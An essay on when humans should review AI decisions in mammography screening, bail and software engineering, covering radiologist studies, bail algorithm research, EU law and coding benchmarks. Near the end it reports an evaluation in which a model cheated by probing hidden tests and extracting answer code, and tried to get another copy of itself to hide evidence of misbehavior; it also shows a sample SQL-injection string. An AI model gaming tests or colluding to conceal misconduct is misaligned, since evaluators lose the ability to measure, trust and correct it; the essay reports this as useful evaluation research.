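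Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team measured accuracy in this experiment as agreement with the averaged judgments of five specialists.

The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. Clinical histories did, by about 4 percent. The radiologists did move their estimates toward the program's predictions. They did better when the predictions strongly indicated that a condition was absent and worse when the predictions were uncertain, and the two effects canceled out.

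Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. Odds are the probability that a patient has a condition divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. The model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the program's prediction should change the odds. A radiologist who used it correctly would give it and their own judgment a weight of 1 each, and would count only what the program adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own judgment 0.88. They also treated the program's prediction as an independent second opinion, although it used the same X-ray they did.

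In an invented example, 10 percent of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50 percent, while the program puts it at 30 percent. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent takes it as evidence for the condition, because 30 percent is well above the 10 percent base rate. At full weight, the prediction would multiply the odds by about 3.9. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises from 50 to 59 percent. But the program's lower estimate was based on the same shadow, so the radiologist's estimate should probably have gone down. Updates in the wrong direction were possible in 22.5 percent of the assessments.

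Given this behavior, Agarwal and colleagues favor giving most cases either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The program would decide the cases it predicts with high confidence, and radiologists would read those where its prediction is uncertain. They calculated the best division for one common finding, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the program should decide almost every case. No matter how high that cost is, radiologists should read no more than about half of the cases, mostly without AI help.

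This division depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, so training might change the best division. A radiologist who receives only the hard cases may also start to read differently.

Experience changes how radiologists respond to AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as they read more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate, since they may have learned when to trust the AI or just stopped challenging its findings.

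PRAIM's safety net avoids part of the problem because it shows the program's assessment only after the radiologist has made their own, and only when the program rates the mammogram as highly suspicious. That may be why better predictions led to better results in PRAIM.

### Systems that clear images with no human reader

On September 2, 2026, Vara announced that its AI software had received European certification to report clearly normal mammograms without any radiologist reading them. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that the certification covers only this decision. At least one radiologist must still read every other examination, and the certification applies to organized screening, not to women who come in with symptoms. Whether a screening program may use the software this way depends on national guidelines, and Vara doesn't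 expect programs to adopt it immediately.

Vara's main published evidence is PRAIM, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM did not test AI clearing mammograms alone, since two radiologists read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues did calculate what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, because the safety net works on the other examinations. Recalls would have fallen by 15 percent and reading workload by 57 percent.

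The calculation is encouraging, but the only missed cancers it counts are those that radiologists found in the tagged images. Cancers that both the program and the radiologists overlooked would appear later as interval cancers. Vara also has an interest in the result, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is the second author of the PRAIM paper.

Vara offers a monitoring system in place of a human reader. It tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and each site's cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. Humans therefore oversee the system as a whole instead of reviewing its individual outputs. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, although The Next Web notes that the requirement doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

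This monitoring should catch a sudden fault, such as a new scanner whose images the program misreads. A slow decline would be harder to detect. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year, which means about 150 cancers. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about 12, so if the program began to miss one cancer in twelve, the decline could go unnoticed for a year or more.

Machines were allowed to work alone earlier in other fields of medicine. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports a European clearance for ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist.

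Recent FDA decisions in radiology have kept a person in the process. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Hall, 2026) reports that a breast-imaging product the FDA cleared in early 2026 only moves urgent scans up a radiologist's worklist. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Their designation is meant to speed up development and doesn't permit their sale. Two American radiology organizations had earlier asked the agency to hold off on autonomous programs altogether, arguing that nobody had research-based criteria for ensuring that such programs would work equally well at different hospitals (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

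### Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Agarwal and colleagues quote him in their paper, and their results partly support his prediction. The 2019 program they used beat most of their radiologists at judging whether chest X-rays showed particular conditions. But it covered only a short list of conditions, and it lacked the clinical histories that helped the radiologists.

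Hinton's advice about training was bad. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that many countries have 30 percent fewer radiologists than they need. If medical schools had followed his advice, the shortage would presumably be worse. Demand also grew. In the study of lung scans, the number of scans rose by 16 percent, while each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same period, fewer radiologists were reading these scans each month, though the hospitals didn't necessarily employ fewer, since radiologists do other work too. AI may still reduce the number of radiologists a hospital needs for a task, even while the profession is short of people.

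Better programs alone won't remove every reason for keeping a human reader. In screening, accuracy is already a fairly weak reason for a person to read images a program classifies as clearly normal, going by the 20 cancers PRAIM reported in almost 155,000 such examinations. It is a much stronger reason for a person to read the uncertain images, where Agarwal and colleagues found that people did better than the program.

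Someone must still be liable for a missed cancer when no doctor has seen the image, and a lower error rate doesn't determine who. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines, a risk assessment and a review of the legal consequences before programs replace human readers. A hospital might therefore keep a radiologist for legal reasons, even one who never improves a result. Changing the law could remove that need without any progress in AI.

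The 461,818 women in PRAIM had only two breast cancers at stage IV, the most advanced stage. Even a study that large can't establish how often a program misses a type of tumor that rare. A radiologist may never have seen one either, but might notice that an image looks strange and ask a colleague.

Changes in equipment and population can make a good AI program perform worse after its approval. Several countries are extending screening to women in their forties and early seventies, while PRAIM covered ages 50 to 69. Software updates can also change performance, so results from a trial of one version don't automatically apply to the next. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version did better, giving its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one.

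As long as radiologists read every image, their disagreements with the program provide an early warning of such changes. Most of that information will be lost if the program clears images alone. Screening services could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared images, but cancers among them are so rare that a 5 percent sample of the images cleared in PRAIM would have contained about one of the 20 cancers. Detecting a change in how many cancers the program misses would require a very large sample, and the larger the sample, the less reading time the program saves.

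## Deciding who is released on bail

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, whereas a screening service learns about most of the cancers it missed, even if it takes years. Bail also differs from screening because people want more from the decision than accuracy, so there could be good reasons for a judge to decide even if a machine predicted better than every judge.

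### What a bail judge decides

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the person outright, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require a money deposit, or refuse release. The judge does not rule on guilt at this stage. In most places, the judge has to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again before the case ends.

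An algorithm can estimate the risk of releasing a defendant, but someone must still choose how much risk justifies jailing a person who may be innocent. In New York City, defendants who stay in jail spend about two months there on average. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) lists the consequences of detention, which include harm to the family, a higher chance of conviction and worse job prospects afterward. As with missed tumors and needless scans, the right threshold depends on how bad each outcome is. That depends on what people value, so two judges who agree about the risk can reasonably disagree about whether to release the defendant.

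### The New York study

For a 2018 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of 758,027 New York defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whose cases reached a release decision. In the data they analyzed, judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. State law allowed judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so the team trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. The model builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The team then tested it on 110,938 cases not used in training.

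Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognized it and thought jail was worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones to separate these explanations. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so both kinds see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent, and the next fifth jailed an extra 6.6 percent of all defendants. If the stricter judges had ranked people as the model did, all of these extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only a third did. The extra jailing reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number of people in the model's order would have reduced them by 20.1 percent, a gap that leniency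 alone can't explain.

The team also simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by risk and releases those with the lowest. If it released as many people as the judges did, missed court dates would fall by about 25 percent. If it allowed as many missed dates as the judges did, the share of defendants in jail would fall from 26.4 to 15.4 percent. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants, where the model also predicted new arrests, the gains were smaller, at 19 percent less misconduct or 24.5 percent fewer people jailed.

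These figures assume that judges would follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues offer them as a measure of the possible gain and expect courts to use such a model only as an aid. Other risk tools have outperformed people by a much smaller margin. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, a widely used risk tool.

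Judges can see things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and these could matter like the broken leg in Meehl's example. To test whether such information helped, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the records alone. The second model ranked defendants better than the judges did and achieved roughly half of the risk model's gain. Models of individual judges also did better than the actual decisions, so the improvement didn't come only from averaging many opinions. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern seems to have made their predictions worse on average.

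### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the simulation, the algorithm releases some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. This selective labels problem can bias the results if judges used facts missing from the data to decide whom to release.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with gang tattoos. Suppose judges can see the tattoos, know that they signal high risk, and jail every young defendant who has one. The outcome data then include only young people without tattoos, which makes young defendants look safer than they are. An algorithm that released all young defendants would appear to do well in a simulation but do badly in practice.

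To estimate the missing outcomes, the team assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Most of the estimated gain came from jailing people whom judges had released, and that part does not depend on the assumption, because the records show whether those people missed court. Even under the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by about 14 percent at the same release rate, or jailing by about 19 percent at the same rate of missed dates. The advantage is therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain.

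Selective labels also affect how an algorithm learns, since its training examples come only from people judges released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes. Their corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately and eliminated the racial discrimination they measured. If the result holds elsewhere, better statistics can overcome part of what looks like a fixed limit of bail algorithms.

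### Aims the algorithm is not scored on

Kleinberg and colleagues call the second obstacle omitted payoff bias. An algorithm may beat judges on the outcome that researchers measure while doing worse on something else that judges care about.

In an invented example, a missed court date does 10 units of harm and jailing someone does 4. One defendant is a mother of two small children, and jailing her does another 3 units of harm to them.

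| | Mother of two | Man who lives alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing court if released | 60% | 45% |
| Expected harm if released | 6 | 4.5 |
| Harm if jailed | 7 | 4 |

A judge who takes the children into account releases the mother and jails the man, for a total expected harm of 10. An algorithm that ranks people only by risk, and must also release one of the two, jails the mother and releases the man, for a total of 11.5. Over 100 such pairs, the judge's choices lead to 60 missed court dates and the algorithm's to 45. A researcher who had data only on court dates would report that the algorithm cut missed dates by 25 percent and that the judge had ranked the defendants wrongly, even though the algorithm's decisions do more harm in total when the children are included.

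Whether the judge *should* count the children is a legal and moral question. In New York, a judge could consider family circumstances only as evidence about whether the defendant would return to court. A judge who considered them for any other reason would be pursuing an aim the law had ruled out, which some people would call mercy and others bias.

The team tested the omitted aims they had data on. An algorithm trained only on missed court dates also reduced new arrests, including arrests for violent crimes. It slightly increased the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed, from 88.9 to 90.1 percent. When the team prevented any increase in that share, the algorithm kept almost all of its advantage. The data did not include jobs or family status, so they couldn't test the aim in the example above.

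In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more closely. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines.

But judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. She argues that judges who follow a recommendation have less to fear if the decision turns out badly. McKay (2025) similarly observes in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. The Philadelphia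 result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

Bail is still one of the easier legal decisions to evaluate because its legal aims are narrow. Kleinberg and colleagues chose it for that reason and warn against applying the same argument to sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. A later section covers formal models of incomplete objectives.

### Judges who override an algorithm

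The New York study compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's. Most courts that use an algorithm let the judge see its advice and then decide, so it matters in practice whether judges improve decisions when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

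The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as prior convictions and pending charges, then gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for anyone who gets a 6 for the risk of a new arrest, which is about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to jail.

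In bail decisions, a judge's overrides are better assessed by whether the judge picks the safer defendants to release than by the simple majority test. The published figures imply that roughly 30 percent of released defendants whom the algorithm had flagged for jail later missed court or were arrested again. Because most did neither, a count of right and wrong predictions would favor releasing nearly everyone.

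Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 85 percent who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants the same way as the algorithm would match it exactly, however lenient the judge was, so any difference must come from ranking defendants better or worse.

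Selective labels are a problem here too, because some of the 85 percent of defendants the algorithm would release were in jail, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released. Suppose that, among defendants with scores low enough for the algorithm to release them, some judges release 80 percent and see misconduct by 12 percent of those they release. Others release 90 percent and see misconduct by 13 percent. Extending this trend suggests that a judge who released them all would see misconduct by 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but the team used this method, which works because judges receive cases almost at random.

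By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. The 2023 version had not been peer reviewed, but Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 percent figure in the journal version.

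The result depends heavily on extending those lines correctly. Without the near-random assignment of judges, the share who did worse could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, because of the missing outcomes. The team got similar results when it drew the lines in several ways, defined misconduct differently, and grouped defendants by race, age and charge. That makes the finding fairly convincing for this city.

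### What the better judges did differently

The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics, experience and release rates, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues conclude that these judges did better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

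The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings from the court's pretrial staff. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they overreacted by jailing many more low-risk people, which did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, they attached much more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, and they more often ordered treatment or counseling.

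This partly restores the case for human review. Some judges improve on the algorithm by using facts it lacks, which is consistent with the broken-leg argument. An obvious policy would let those judges override the algorithm's recommendation and require the rest to follow it. But although the share of good judges can be estimated fairly reliably, most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones. Training may be more practical. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set money bail.

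In another study, reported by Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is the share of judges who make mistakes, not the size of the mistakes, so it doesn't support the article's claim that replacing judges would make predictions 20 percent more accurate. It is lower than the 90 percent but doesn't contradict it, because an inconsistent judge can do worse than an algorithm without making systematic mistakes. Rambachan also stressed that replacing judges wouldn't necessarily be better, since that depends on what the justice system is for.

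Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use an algorithm more wisely. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

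### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if every judge did worse than the algorithm, a defendant could still object to losing their freedom without getting to speak to anyone. A hearing lets defendants correct an error in their record or explain why they missed a past court date. It also treats them as people the court owes a reply, which is a reason to hold a hearing even if it never changes the result.

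Courts often honor this right badly. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually made the decision before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. If an algorithm replaced such a judge, defendants would lose much less than a real hearing, but real hearings would become harder to restore.

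Defendants also need reasons they can dispute. A person can challenge "you missed two court dates last year" by showing that one notice went to the wrong address. A score that comes from hundreds of interacting decision trees is much harder to challenge. A simple points system can give reasons like the missed court dates. In the mid-Atlantic city, it predicted misconduct nearly as well as the more complex type of model from the New York study, so courts there would have lost little accuracy by using it. The loss may be larger elsewhere, since Kleinberg and colleagues got a 25 percent larger gain from their model than from a standard statistical formula.

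A third consideration is that somebody should answer for the decision. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes the problem as knowing who is responsible once a system informs or replaces a choice that an identifiable person used to make. An appeal court can ask a judge to justify an order, and voters can remove an elected judge. No one can do either to an algorithm, but the officials who buy it and set it up could answer for it. This argument requires a responsible person, but not necessarily one who reviews every case.

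### What European law requires

Two European laws impose duties based on some of these reasons. They don't bind American courts, but they are the best-known attempts to require human oversight by law.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which would probably include a bail algorithm. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output, stop the system, understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so the duty for a court's risk tool would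 start in December 2027.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 22 is more likely to apply to a loan or job application than to bail, because a separate directive with a similar rule covers criminal justice.

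Article 14 is mostly about whether the overseer can catch errors and prevent harm. Article 22 comes closer to the idea of a hearing because it gives rights to the person affected, but it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues expect that most AI deployments will involve some human and therefore fall outside the rule, even if nobody knows what that human contributes. They also criticize a proposed EU liability law, since withdrawn, that would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Under that law, an organization could have gained legally by adding a person, even if that person improved nothing.

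### Whether the human can do the job

Ben Green, whose criticism of vague oversight rules came up in the first section, has a more basic objection to policies that require human oversight. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. He argues that the evidence doesn't support it.

The bail research supports him on accuracy. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city were trained professionals with full power to override the tool, and most of them made the results worse. Article 14 would require that overseers be able to understand the tool and know about overreliance, but these judges erred mainly by overriding it for bad reasons. A warning about overreliance could encourage more bad overrides.

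Green's objection doesn't refute the other reasons for human review. A judge who doesn't improve the prediction can still hear the defendant, explain the order and correct mistakes in the record. These tasks take time and a willingness to listen, and a legislature could require both directly. A law that only requires a human somewhere in the process doesn't ensure accurate decisions or a proper hearing.

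Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, a person in a complex automated system may absorb the blame when it fails. The public then holds whoever made the last decision responsible, even if the system's design gave that person little chance of preventing the failure.

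Judges are more likely to be blamed for releasing the wrong person than for jailing the wrong person. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits a murder, everyone can see who made the decision, but nobody can prove that someone the judge jailed would have returned to court without trouble. A judge therefore has a stronger reason to follow a recommendation to jail than to release against it. Judges' behavior before elections fits this. Albright's finding suggests that a lenient recommendation can also shield the judge, who can sometimes pass the blame to the algorithm. In either case, the defendant may find that nobody is really accountable for the decision.

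Elish's point is a reason to blame people in proportion to how much control they have. If a judge has five minutes and no way to question the score, most of the responsibility should fall on the officials who chose the tool and set the schedule. They can also do more to fix the problem, for example by testing whether judges' overrides help before writing a rule that depends on them.

Even that test may be impossible with newer tools. Relins and Birks argue that the evidence on narrow risk scores doesn't carry over to general-purpose language models. A court can compare a numerical score with later outcomes, as Angelova and colleagues did, but there is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of persuasive prose about a defendant. The model may also do the analysis the human reviewer was supposed to do. Their preprint is about policing and draws on existing research, not a new experiment. They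 recommend that police stop using such models in operations until there is adequate evidence that the models are safe.

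## Writing software

Software is more like chess than like bail in that a computer can run code and check the result, while no program can score a paragraph about a defendant. It is also the field to which Amodei applied the lesson of chess. The comparison holds to the extent that automatic checks cover what people want from software.

### Why software looks like a game

A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and checks whether the output matches the expected one. A model can try a repair, see which tests fail and try again without asking anyone. Its developers can also train it to favor attempts that pass, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from the games it won.

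SWE-bench, a widely used measure of AI programming, takes its problems from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives a description of a real fault and the code from before it was repaired. The model is not given the tests used to check its work. A repair counts only if the new code passes every test, both those the old code failed because of the fault and those it already passed.

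In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers screened 1,699 problems from SWE-bench for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from solving a few percent of SWE-bench problems to nearly all of them in two years.

### What tests leave out

Suppose a company wants its staff to be able to look up customers by name, and a programmer or a model writes this function:

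```
def find_customer(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

A test looks up "Alice" in a database, gets her record and passes. But a search for "O'Brien" crashes, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name. Nobody wrote down that names can contain apostrophes, since everyone knows it. Worse, anyone who types `' OR '1'='1` as the name gets every customer's record, because the search condition becomes "the name is empty or 1 equals 1", which is always true.

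The code could also be hard to maintain. If programmers had copied the same line into twenty other files, every test would still pass, but someone would have to find and fix each copy. The company's privacy rules might also forbid staff to search for customers by name, in which case even a perfect version would be a mistake. Better tests would catch the apostrophe and the security hole once somebody had thought to check for them, but no test of the code can show whether the company should have wanted the feature.

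The evidence on security is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Pearce and colleagues that about 40 percent of the code GitHub's Copilot suggested in security-relevant situations was vulnerable. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) notes that another team found AI code not demonstrably less secure than human code. People also write functions like the one above, with security holes that pass the tests.

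Tests can also fail to check whether a change achieved its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents wrote to make software faster and that the projects accepted. Of the 30 it measured, 18 delivered the gain on the main workload, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change worked. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that AI-written tests detect faults less well than human-written ones, so passing them is weaker evidence when a model wrote both the code and the tests.

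### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, asked four maintainers to judge 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and 2025 and addressed 95 problems in three projects. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

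METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model whose changes were accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50. After this correction, the models still scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

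Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The objections became milder with newer Anthropic models, shifting from faulty behavior toward poor style.

The study probably understates what AI can do now. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a maintainer objected, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the jobs were also small, and larger changes leave more room for error. The original human repairs averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks.

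Maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, although they rated those changes as 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average. People who know a project well agree on whether a change roughly does its job but disagree about the finishing touches. There is no settled right answer for the finishing touches, so a model can't be shown to outperform people at them in the way Stockfish outperforms Carlsen.

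### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also fail a correct solution. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported a similar check of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set that OpenAI had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified.

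| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems OpenAI examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Problems with serious flaws | At least 59.4% of the 138 | 200 by AI-assisted review, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the difficult problems OpenAI selected from the set. OpenAI's final estimate for SWE-Bench Pro was about 30 percent, and it withdrew its recommendation.

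In 35.5 percent of the audited Verified problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description left out. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

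METR's maintainers found this kind of unfairness much less often. They also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests across 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately examined the hardest problems, and a change that fails an unfair test may have faults of its own.

Models sometimes pass the unfair tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter from the software's release notes, which it had apparently learned in training.

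The SWE-Bench Pro scores raise a similar suspicion. The best model passed 80.3 percent of the problems. If about 30 percent are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the whole set. For the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

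Lax tests are a problem in SWE-bench Verified too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project that wrote stricter tests, which rejected 19.78 percent of the top 30 agents' changes that had passed the original tests.

### When passing the test is cheating

A chess engine can't win by making an illegal move, because the program that runs the game blocks illegal moves. But a coding agent works on a computer that may also hold the tests or traces of the answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which access to such material made the model's ability almost impossible to measure.

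METR's usual measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

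If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The highest figure surely overstates the model's ability, because a model that finds the answer on the computer hasn't shown that it could do the job without it. But the lowest may understate that ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. To choose between them, someone has to decide which methods are acceptable and check how the model passed. METR can only classify the cheating it detects, and it warns that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to hide its misbehavior.

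A system that is skilled at a task may still do things people didn't ask for. OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehavior.

### Fewer human reviewers

Before AI, programmers usually read each other's changes before merging them. This practice, a clear case of output review, is shrinking fast at some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity, measured as merged changes per engineer, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

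The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes. The total number of changes had roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. Review changed as follows:

| Share of all changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
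| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

About half of all changes received a human approval without any comment, and that share stayed the same.

The share of the company's code changes that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, because reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while changes of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8. Programmers were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks.

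If the lost human comments had been catching many serious errors, reversals should have become more common. Perhaps the comments rarely caught such errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. The errors may also still be there. A team reverses a change only after someone notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. In their paper, He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they say their measures miss defects, outages and declining maintainability.

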